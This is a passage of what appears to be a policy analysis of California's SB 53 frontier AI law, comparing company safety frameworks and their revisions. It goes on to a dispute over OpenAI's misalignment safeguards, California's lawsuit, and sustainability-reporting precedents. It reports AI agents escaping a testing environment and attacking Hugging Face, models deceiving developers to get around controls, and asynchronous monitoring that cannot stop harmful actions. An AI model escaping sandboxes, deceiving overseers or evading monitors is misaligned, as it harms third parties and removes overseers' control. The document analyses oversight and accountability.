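Law firms have summarised the clause with varying care. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that developers "that already disclose this information" in their cards would count as compliant. ZwillGen wrote that publishing a system or model card "can fulfill these obligations". Both statements are correct, but a client who read only the second might conclude that any card is enough. In Edelman's account, such shorthand from advisers is one way that people come to accept the form of a practice in place of its content.

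The Assembly committee knew that cards "vary widely in detail and depth", and warned that this could make some models look safer than others. Yet the act encourages but expressly does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports. A developer whose card had little detail could cite that wording if an official pointed to a competitor's fuller card.

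### How the frameworks compared when the law took effect

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the California law. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document setting out what it thinks best practice should be.

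OpenAI adopted the same arrangement five months later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. In its 28 May announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond current law.

Keeping its voluntary framework separate from its compliance document lets a company make ambitious promises without turning each one into a legal duty. But readers then have to check which document contains a promise. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes the framework required by the law. If only the compliance document counts as that framework, a company could withdraw a promise from its voluntary framework without explaining why.

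The next table uses the framework versions that METR and SaferAI examined in late 2025, just before the law applied. Microsoft represents the companies that published after the first three. The thresholds are for biological weapons or similar threats, except xAI's, which is for loss of control.

| Developer | Threshold | If a model crosses it | Outside evaluation | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
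| Anthropic | Could "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Stronger safeguards | Yearly review of procedure, not of results | Against most attackers, including some state programmes |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks them necessary | Six required areas of practice |
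| Google DeepMind | Extra harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | Mitigations, with room to weigh competitors' risks | Possible outside advice, no audit | Levels based on a scale from the think tank RAND |
| Meta | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Outside experts "where relevant" | As far as "commercially practicable" at the critical level |
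| xAI | Dishonest in half or more of answers on a test called MASK | Vague decision procedure | "May" give outside testers access | Against "a motivated non-state actor" |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift", on a four-level scale | Safeguards that rise with the level | Internal audit; outside security testers "where appropriate" | Against most cybercrime groups and insiders, at the high level |

xAI's threshold is the only numerical one in the table, and it is weak, because a model that lied in 49 per cent of its answers would pass. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, but the September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates". All twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

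The companies were more specific about protecting model weights than about preventing misuse. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best competitor's practice on every point would score 74 per cent for securing its weights and 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. They suggested that security teams can use established cybersecurity protocols, while developers are still inventing safeguards against misuse.

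Internal use is the hardest point to compare. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at its "Critical" level, and Meta would stop developing a model whose critical risk it couldn't mitigate. Both rules apply only at the highest level of danger, so they leave out much of what happens between training and release. OpenAI has disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The public will not learn much more under SB 53, because developers send their summaries of internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

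### Commitments added and withdrawn

Some developers weakened their frameworks shortly before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In February, xAI had promised to have outside testers try to break its safeguards and to notify law enforcement of certain threats immediately. On 20 August, it changed both promises to say that it "may" do these things. On 22 September, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models (revision dates from Future of Life Institute, 2025).

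Anthropic had changed course too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that, around the release of Claude Opus 4, the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The outlet later added that a marked-up document on Anthropic's site did discuss the change. These companies may have anticipated the California law, but Google DeepMind's reference to competitors suggests that competition was the more direct cause.

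The largest withdrawal came after the law took effect. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The company now only considers a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic published extensive reasons, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions since then, as many as the company issued from 2023 to 2025.

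The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of its expert reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Companies also added commitments. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and its *Voluntary Commitments* now lists harmful manipulation among the risks its compliance framework covers. Meta described its threat modelling in more detail and added provisions on loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework now covers internal deployment. Future AGI (2026), an AI vendor, reports that an April update also introduced a lower set of capability levels to give earlier warning.

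Most of these additions concern subjects that SB 53 or the EU's code of practice lists, while the clearest withdrawals concern pausing, which SB 53 does not require. We would expect this pattern if companies had begun to use those lists as their reference point. But competition explains the withdrawals at least as well, because a pause would set a company back more than any other promise in its framework, and some companies explicitly tied their pause promises to what rivals do.

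### What independent graders found

SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks' written commitments against 65 weighted criteria, but did not test whether companies kept them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. They are low partly because the benchmark is based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods.

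A company that combined its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). NVIDIA, for example, was best at building awareness of risk into daily work. A newcomer that copied only those five would therefore miss much of the best practice. One explanation the researchers noted is that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

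The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement. For the July 2026 index, seven reviewers examined evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Developer | Safety framework grade, December 2025 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
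| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

These five companies' average score on the institute's numerical scale hardly changed, from 1.90 to 1.94, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from 1.0 to 1.7. If SB 53 had quickly moved the companies towards a single minimum, the gap should have shrunk. But five companies over about half a year are a small sample, and a one-step change may reflect the reviewers' judgement more than the documents.

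The institute's reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the thresholds were rarely quantitative and it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, for example. xAI names no decision-making authority or oversight body, which in one reviewer's opinion made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

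### Companies that publish more than the law asks

Anthropic has published much more than the summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 requires. In October 2025, before the law applied, it released a full argument about the danger that its models might sabotage people's work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two critical reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

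Anthropic has since produced such reports regularly. For a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR an unredacted draft and other internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but identified places that needed more analysis. METR (2026) then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI systems that automate AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

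Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also discusses two models that the company uses only internally, although SB 53 would have let Anthropic report on internal use to the state in confidence. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the report also covers several of the company's own lapses, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

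Other developers have also occasionally gone further than the law requires. In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study in which METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could slip out of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the public version.

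These examples suggest that not every developer is drifting towards the legal minimum, but they haven't raised that minimum. Every framework has to address "industry-consensus best practices", and one company's habit doesn't yet qualify as one. If several competitors started publishing long risk reports with outside reviews, a developer that published neither would have more to explain when its framework addressed those practices.

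## Who decides what a company's own safety framework requires?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write and forbids them to mislead the public about their compliance. An unclear sentence in a framework can therefore matter as much as a vague term in the law. A dispute over one such sentence began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

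OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this rating to models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

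The framework has a table of the safeguards that a "high" cybersecurity rating triggers. One entry requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control, while other entries cover people misusing a model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitments legally binding, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the replies Nolan quoted, the company disputed what its framework required but did not dispute that the law made the framework binding.

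OpenAI did not claim to have met the disputed standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model asynchronously, which meant the system could detect harmful actions but not stop them. The company acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it shows that its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI's defence was that the standard did not apply. In a note in the card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was meant to require misalignment safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

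### Two readings of one table

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column of the framework's table that describes risks. There, OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy could bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI interprets that condition as also applying to the safeguards column. This makes practical sense, because a model that cannot act for long on its own is much less likely to escape.

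The stricter reading applies the safeguards column as written. The column has a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy, so OpenAI could have added one if it had wanted to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Two other passages in the framework favour the stricter reading. One is in a separate table, under long-range autonomy, where OpenAI wrote that a high rating in any main risk category calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report. This support is weaker because the column is headed "Potential response" and the row might apply only to models that have long-range autonomy.

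An appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists claims that a developer could establish to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI would have had little reason to include this claim if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. This suggests that the requirement applies to these models too, and that OpenAI can satisfy it by proving that a model cannot act autonomously.

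The readings therefore differ mainly over the burden of proof. OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards necessary once there is evidence of long-range autonomy, while the stricter reading makes them necessary until OpenAI has ruled it out. OpenAI would have struggled to rule it out because, as it admitted in the system card, it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that those substitutes and the judgement of internal experts had shown no such ability. Yet OpenAI was more cautious with the cybersecurity rating in the same card, where it assumed the model had a capability it could not rule out.

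The test results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the new model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

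The stricter reading fits the framework's text better, while OpenAI's fits the reason given for the safeguard. OpenAI could have published its clarification before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have, but instead published it alongside the model that needed it.

### Whose reading counts?

When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group also recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. Most of the people who decide what the framework requires therefore also want to release the model.

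Outside the company, only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not use the law to take its allegation to court. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public finding or enforcement action on the allegation. OpenAI's reading has prevailed in practice, but no official has publicly endorsed it.

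A judge would have few precedents for interpreting a document like this. In contract cases, courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text, which would hurt OpenAI. But a company facing a fine can argue that it deserved clear notice of what was forbidden, even if it wrote the unclear words. SB 53 also protects a developer's statements about compliance if they are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The more ambiguous the framework, the easier it is to defend a claim of compliance.

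### Why a vague promise is safer

A company that adds detail to a training-data summary lowers the chance that an official will find it inadequate. Adding detail to a safety framework has the same effect, but it also raises the chance that the company will break one of its own promises. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to break. A promise that a monitor will check every action before it takes effect fails the first time an engineer switches the monitor off. We can write the company's legal risk as:

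*expected penalty = penalty × (chance that the framework is too thin + chance that the company breaks it)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vague framework has a 5 per cent chance of having too little detail to comply with the law and a 1 per cent chance of being broken by the company. For a precise framework, those chances are 1 per cent and 15 per cent. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation, the expected penalty is $60,000 for the vague framework and $160,000 for the precise one. If New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" raised the chance that the vague framework had too little detail to 20 per cent, its expected penalty would be $210,000, and the precise framework would be the safer choice.

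Bad publicity probably matters more than the fine to companies this large, but it has a similar effect. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment only because OpenAI had written one specific enough to check. The group could not have made the same accusation against a competitor with no misalignment commitment.

Companies can also escape a precise promise by changing it. Johnston described SB 53's floor as very low because a developer may choose its own plan and change it "as needed", provided that it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The act requires the developer to publish a justification for a material change, but not to get an official's approval. A developer that notices a problem early enough can therefore make precise promises with little legal risk. Vague promises avoid both that risk and the embarrassment of a public retraction.

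### Have developers loosened their wording?

OpenAI's legally binding *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is looser than the document at issue in February and has no equivalent of the disputed safeguard. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and applies its risk process to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. It describes its levels for loss of control as mostly "exploratory". For cyberattacks, the highest level repeats the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. A model can stay in development and internal use if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the February dispute arose again under this text, the Midas Project would struggle to identify a commitment that OpenAI had broken.

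The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that legal risk influenced the drafting. Other developers had softened their frameworks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the pause commitment Anthropic dropped was in its voluntary policy, not its legal one. Competition and changing views about safety could explain much of the change.

OpenAI also had good reasons to write a separate document. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is far lower, and OpenAI's new framework uses figures in line with it. The new framework also covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not main risk categories in the Preparedness Framework. It is therefore broader, though OpenAI commits to less in it.

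Developers sometimes need to revise a framework because a commitment turns out to be mistaken. In 2025, OpenAI decided that rerunning its capability tests on a model with safeguards in place was a flawed way to judge those safeguards, and it began assessing each safeguard more closely instead. A law that required OpenAI to keep the original test would have made the framework worse. A company can defend such a revision more easily if it replaces the old commitment with one that is equally easy to check, and publishes the new one before a product launch depends on it.

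### The incident that SB 53 did not reach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days.

The attack reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and the models involved in the attack had reportedly acted on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

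Several experts also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston believed a plain reading supported this, but he noted that one version of the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. In August it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold.

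Even a clear breach of the promise to halt might not have violated SB 53, because by July OpenAI had left that promise out of its legal framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the attack also fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the act to models still in training.

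### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under two laws that are older and more general than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's cover page cites these two laws but not SB 53.

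The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI made misleading public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI allegedly learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

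California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 of these penalties, so the defendants' financial risk depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

OpenAI objected that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack. He said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller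 version of the statement, in which OpenAI added that it had notified the affected organisations. Most of this describes what OpenAI did after the attack, while the deception claim is about what it had told the public before. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Does deception law reward precision?

Florida, like California, is using deception law to police what AI companies tell the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit accusing OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks. Deception laws apply to blog posts and interviews as well as official filings, so a company cannot avoid them by moving a claim from its legal framework to a voluntary policy. They can therefore restore some of the legal force that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lost when the company adopted a separate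 compliance document.

Deception law treats descriptions and promises differently. A precise description of current practice can protect a company if it is accurate. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its monitoring could not prevent harm, so a reader would struggle to claim that OpenAI hid this weakness. A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, since the company may have meant it when it was made. The company risks a deception claim when it keeps telling people that it follows a policy after it has stopped.

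Precise claims are still easier to disprove than general ones, and courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. OpenAI's legal framework includes one fairly specific statement, that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited access to outside networks. California could contrast that statement with the July attack. OpenAI could reply that it had promised to use a sandbox but had not promised that no model could escape it. A company that had promised only "appropriate" security would not need to make that argument.

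How much the suit discourages precision will depend on how the court treats OpenAI's broader assurances. If it finds that phrases such as "robust monitoring" can mislead the public when a company knows of serious gaps, vague wording will offer less protection, and companies will have more reason to explain what their monitoring can and cannot do. If it dismisses such phrases as puffery and penalises only specific claims, lawyers will have another reason to remove detail. Neither ruling would affect the nuisance claim, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created and does not require any promise by the company.

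## What happened when sustainability reporting rules were vague?

California's AI disclosure laws have applied for less than a year, so nobody can yet tell whether disclosures will improve or decline over several rounds of filing. Sustainability reporting laws, which cover companies' effects on people and the environment, have a longer record. Large companies in Britain have published statements on modern slavery since 2016, and American listed companies have reported on conflict minerals since 2014. The European Union replaced a loosely worded reporting directive with detailed standards and then cut them back.

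Critics of these laws tend to confuse non-compliance, thin compliance and convergence. Non-compliance means a company publishes nothing or skips a formal step, such as a director's signature. Thin compliance means it publishes something that satisfies the wording of the law but tells readers little. Convergence means companies move towards what early filers published, which could raise or lower the standard of reporting. A count of missing reports measures non-compliance, and a low average quality score is a sign of thin compliance, but neither is evidence of convergence. To detect convergence, researchers have to follow the same companies over time or compare newcomers with the companies that filed before them.

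### The UK Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million. Each year, they must publish a statement of the steps they took to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains, or state that they took none. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it.

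The Act is much looser about content. It lists six topics that a statement "may" cover, including policies, risks, staff training and performance indicators. The official notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2015) confirm that section 54 does not dictate what a statement must contain, beyond the steps the company has taken. If a company publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply, and the company risks a fine only if it disobeys the order. *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, from the UN's crime office (UNODC), quotes guidance that leaves it to consumers, investors and campaign groups to press companies that do too little.

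Even the largest companies' first modern slavery statements were weak. *FTSE 100 falls short on reporting under Modern Slavery Act* (Hinks, 2016) reported that none of the hundred biggest companies on the London Stock Exchange had reached the highest standards of disclosure. Innovation Forum's *Are modern slavery statements lagging performance* quotes one observer who expected companies to be wary of "releasing more information than others in their sector". That caution could make companies' statements more alike, but only later statements could show whether it did.

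Non-compliance was common. *Feeding a rich nation*, a study of British farming, started from a list of every agricultural company large enough to fall under the Act, not just those that had registered a statement, so it could count missing statements. Of the 48 companies, 24 had a statement in June 2017 and only 9 met all the formal requirements. By comparison, about 98 per cent of UK companies file their annual accounts as company law requires. Food processors, mining companies and hotels had similar records to farms.

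The statements that did exist contained little detail. The researchers scored each one from 0 to 5 on the six suggested topics, and the average total was 12.9 out of 30. Performance indicators scored lowest, averaging 0.4, and nearly 80 per cent of the statements did not mention them.

### Did British companies converge on the early statements?

Two studies followed the same companies into a second round of reporting. For *Modern slavery reporting* (2018), the consultancy Ergon Associates returned to 150 companies whose statements it had analysed in April 2017. It found that only 81 had published a new one by September 2018. The Act sets no deadline, so the other 69 were not necessarily breaking the law. Of the 81 new statements, 58 per cent contained substantial changes, 30 per cent minimal ones, and 12 per cent were identical except for the date. The share longer than 1,000 words rose from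 36 to nearly 50 per cent, but average quality did not change.

One apparent improvement was in sign-off by a senior person, which was missing or unclear in 21 per cent of statements in the earlier round and 6 per cent in the later one. The companies that published again were probably more careful to begin with, so the drop may not show that companies fix breaches of a law's specific requirements while neglecting its suggestions. In the farming study, none of the companies that revised their statements had fixed a missing signature or board approval.

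The farming researchers checked the 43 companies with websites again in June 2018. The number with a statement had risen from 22 to 29, but ten of the statements were from the previous year, so only 44 per cent of the companies had a current one. Six companies had made material revisions, and four of those had raised their scores by two or three points each. The companies that made revisions were already among the best, with an average score of 19.8 in the first round.

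The nine newcomers are the best test of convergence. They had an extra year to prepare and could read what their competitors had published, yet they averaged 8.8 points, compared with 13.2 for the first round. Only one scored above the earlier average, so most would have done better by copying a typical early statement. *Feeding a rich nation* concludes that they had "not learned" from the companies that filed before them.

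The newcomers might still have copied the weakest early statements, since the researchers scored content without comparing wording. Companies that file late may also care less about the subject than those that file on time. But the average quality of farm statements fell slightly because companies with weak statements joined, while the quality of most earlier filers' statements barely changed. The two averages alone might have looked like a race to the bottom.

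Companies do appear to learn from each other in other ways. *Corporate responses to modern slavery risks*, an analysis of statements by large listed companies, finds that the pressure to imitate comes mainly from industry initiatives with several kinds of members. A company that joins such an initiative can adopt its training materials and audit methods without reading a rival's statement.

### Ten years of modern slavery statements

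Reporting quality remained poor for years, though the later studies cover different companies, so their results can't be treated as one series. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Briefings & Analysis of Reporting* assessed the hundred largest listed companies over three reporting cycles and found that most still published generic commitments. Britain's company reporting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, later examined 100 listed companies of various sizes. The Accountant reported that one in ten had no statement and that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Boilerplate was common. According to the Pentland Centre's *Transforming Tomorrow* (2025), a digest of Lancaster University research, 39 per cent of the companies gave performance indicators and explained them, but only 25 per cent reported results.

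The largest companies have since improved. The investment manager CCLA has scored them every year since 2023 for a coalition of investors that had 70 members and £19.3 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. CCLA's *Modern Slavery UK Benchmark 2025* (2025) covers 111 companies, 60 of which had raised their scores in the past year. The average score had risen by 5.6 percentage points since 2023. Thirty-five companies reported finding a case of modern slavery in their own business or among their suppliers, and 11 of these had reported none in 2023 or 2024.

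The Act's wording had not changed, so investor pressure probably caused some of this. CCLA's *Modern Slavery Benchmark*, a web page that tracks 94 companies over all three years, describes how the airline group IAG presented its 2023 result to its board and drew up a plan. IAG's score rose by 34 points in two years. The bank Investec gained 55 points, more than any other company, after it set up a working group and assessed the risks at 261 suppliers.

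CCLA designed the test and also urges companies to do better on it, so it is not a neutral observer. Companies can also learn which sentences earn points. The maker of a software tool called Anti-Slavery Intelligence scored the statements of the 350 largest listed companies and reported the results for the trade body techUK (2026). The statements averaged almost 90 per cent for describing policies and commitments, but 53 percentage points less for evidence that the companies had acted on them. The software maker sells a remedy for this problem, but its finding fits the older studies.

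The scores have not converged either. CCLA still found a large gap between the best and worst companies, and differences in risk between industries did not explain it. Under the same law, companies listed abroad averaged 45 per cent, against 59.6 per cent for British ones (CCLA, 2026).

Officials have tried to raise the standard through guidance. In 2017, the Home Office changed its advice on the six topics from "may" to "should aim to", but the next year's studies found no general improvement. The UK government's *Transparency in supply chains* now explains how to comply with "the letter and spirit" of section 54, and CCLA judged that this 2025 version raised expectations significantly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Financial Regulation* (2025) explains that ministers have also signalled standardised contents and stronger penalties. In July 2026, however, the law firm Linklaters still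 described the Act's requirements as light, with no mandatory content.

### Conflict minerals and the answer "we don't know"

The American conflict-minerals rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010. It covers tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, whose trade has funded armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and neighbouring countries. A listed company that needs these metals for its products must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" and describe it in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the inquiry suggests that the metals may come from the region, the company generally has to investigate their source and route, which is called due diligence. The SEC did not specify what makes an inquiry reasonable.

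Most of the first filers, in 2014, did not know where their minerals came from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a sample of them. In that sample, 94 per cent of companies said they had done due diligence, but 67 per cent could not determine whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours, according to the trade publication FDAnews. The medical-device maker Medtronic also could not name a country of origin.

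The SEC's 2012 rule allowed this answer only temporarily. Companies could describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for two years, or four if they were small. In April 2014, a federal appeals court held that requiring companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated the First Amendment. The SEC's staff then told companies that they did not have to use any of the official labels, including "undeterminable", so companies could keep giving the same answer in their own words. In 2017, the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported only its initial inquiry.

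For the next decade, many companies kept reporting that they could not determine where their minerals came from. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) estimated that 67 per cent of the companies that did due diligence for their 2015 filings could not confirm the source. JD Supra reported from the same study that about 97 per cent could not tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) found the 2020 filings similar to earlier ones. Later editions of *Conflict Minerals* put the share of companies that investigated and could not determine the origin at 53 per cent for 2022 and 62 per cent for 2023.

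The apparent improvement and relapse between 2015 and 2023 may mean little. GAO sampled 100 filings in 2023, so chance alone could put its estimate off by about ten percentage points in either direction. GAO also draws a new sample each time instead of following the same companies, so we cannot use its results to determine whether early filers improved while newcomers did worse, or whether companies copied each other. The percentage would stay stable if companies had converged on an easy answer, but also if each company reused its own text.

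GAO points out that smuggling makes gold in particular hard to trace, so a company that writes "we could not determine the origin" may be telling the truth after a serious search. Another company may write the same sentence after sending its suppliers one questionnaire. GAO's percentages combine the two, although only the company that relied on the questionnaire is complying thinly. A reader would have to judge the search each company describes to tell them apart.

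Non-compliance is a separate problem. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reported that 1,321 companies filed in 2014 and 1,005 in 2022. Not all of the missing companies broke the rule, since a company may merge, leave the stock market or stop using the minerals. The article also noted that a company faces no sanction for discovering that its purchases supported conflict, as long as it reports this. The legal risk comes from failing to file, and a company can remove that risk by filing a report that its search was unsuccessful.

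### The EU's detailed standards and the retreat from them

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 required large companies to describe their policies, results and risks on the environment, employees, human rights and corruption. It was supposed to make reports more consistent and comparable, but it let companies choose among several reporting frameworks, and the accompanying guidelines were not binding. Companies could comply and still produce reports that were almost impossible to compare. EU legislators concluded that many reports left out important information, and in 2022 they replaced the directive with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, or CSRD.

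The CSRD came with detailed standards that set out more than a thousand data points. A company still had to judge which topics were material to its business, but the standards then specified what to report on those topics. The first companies published reports under the standards in 2025.

In February 2025, as the first reports were coming out, the European Commission proposed scaling back the rules in a simplification package called the Omnibus. The final version took effect on 18 March 2026. A company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The previous threshold was 250 employees. The consultancy Nexio Projects estimated in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) that roughly 80 per cent of the companies once covered no longer have to use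 the standards.

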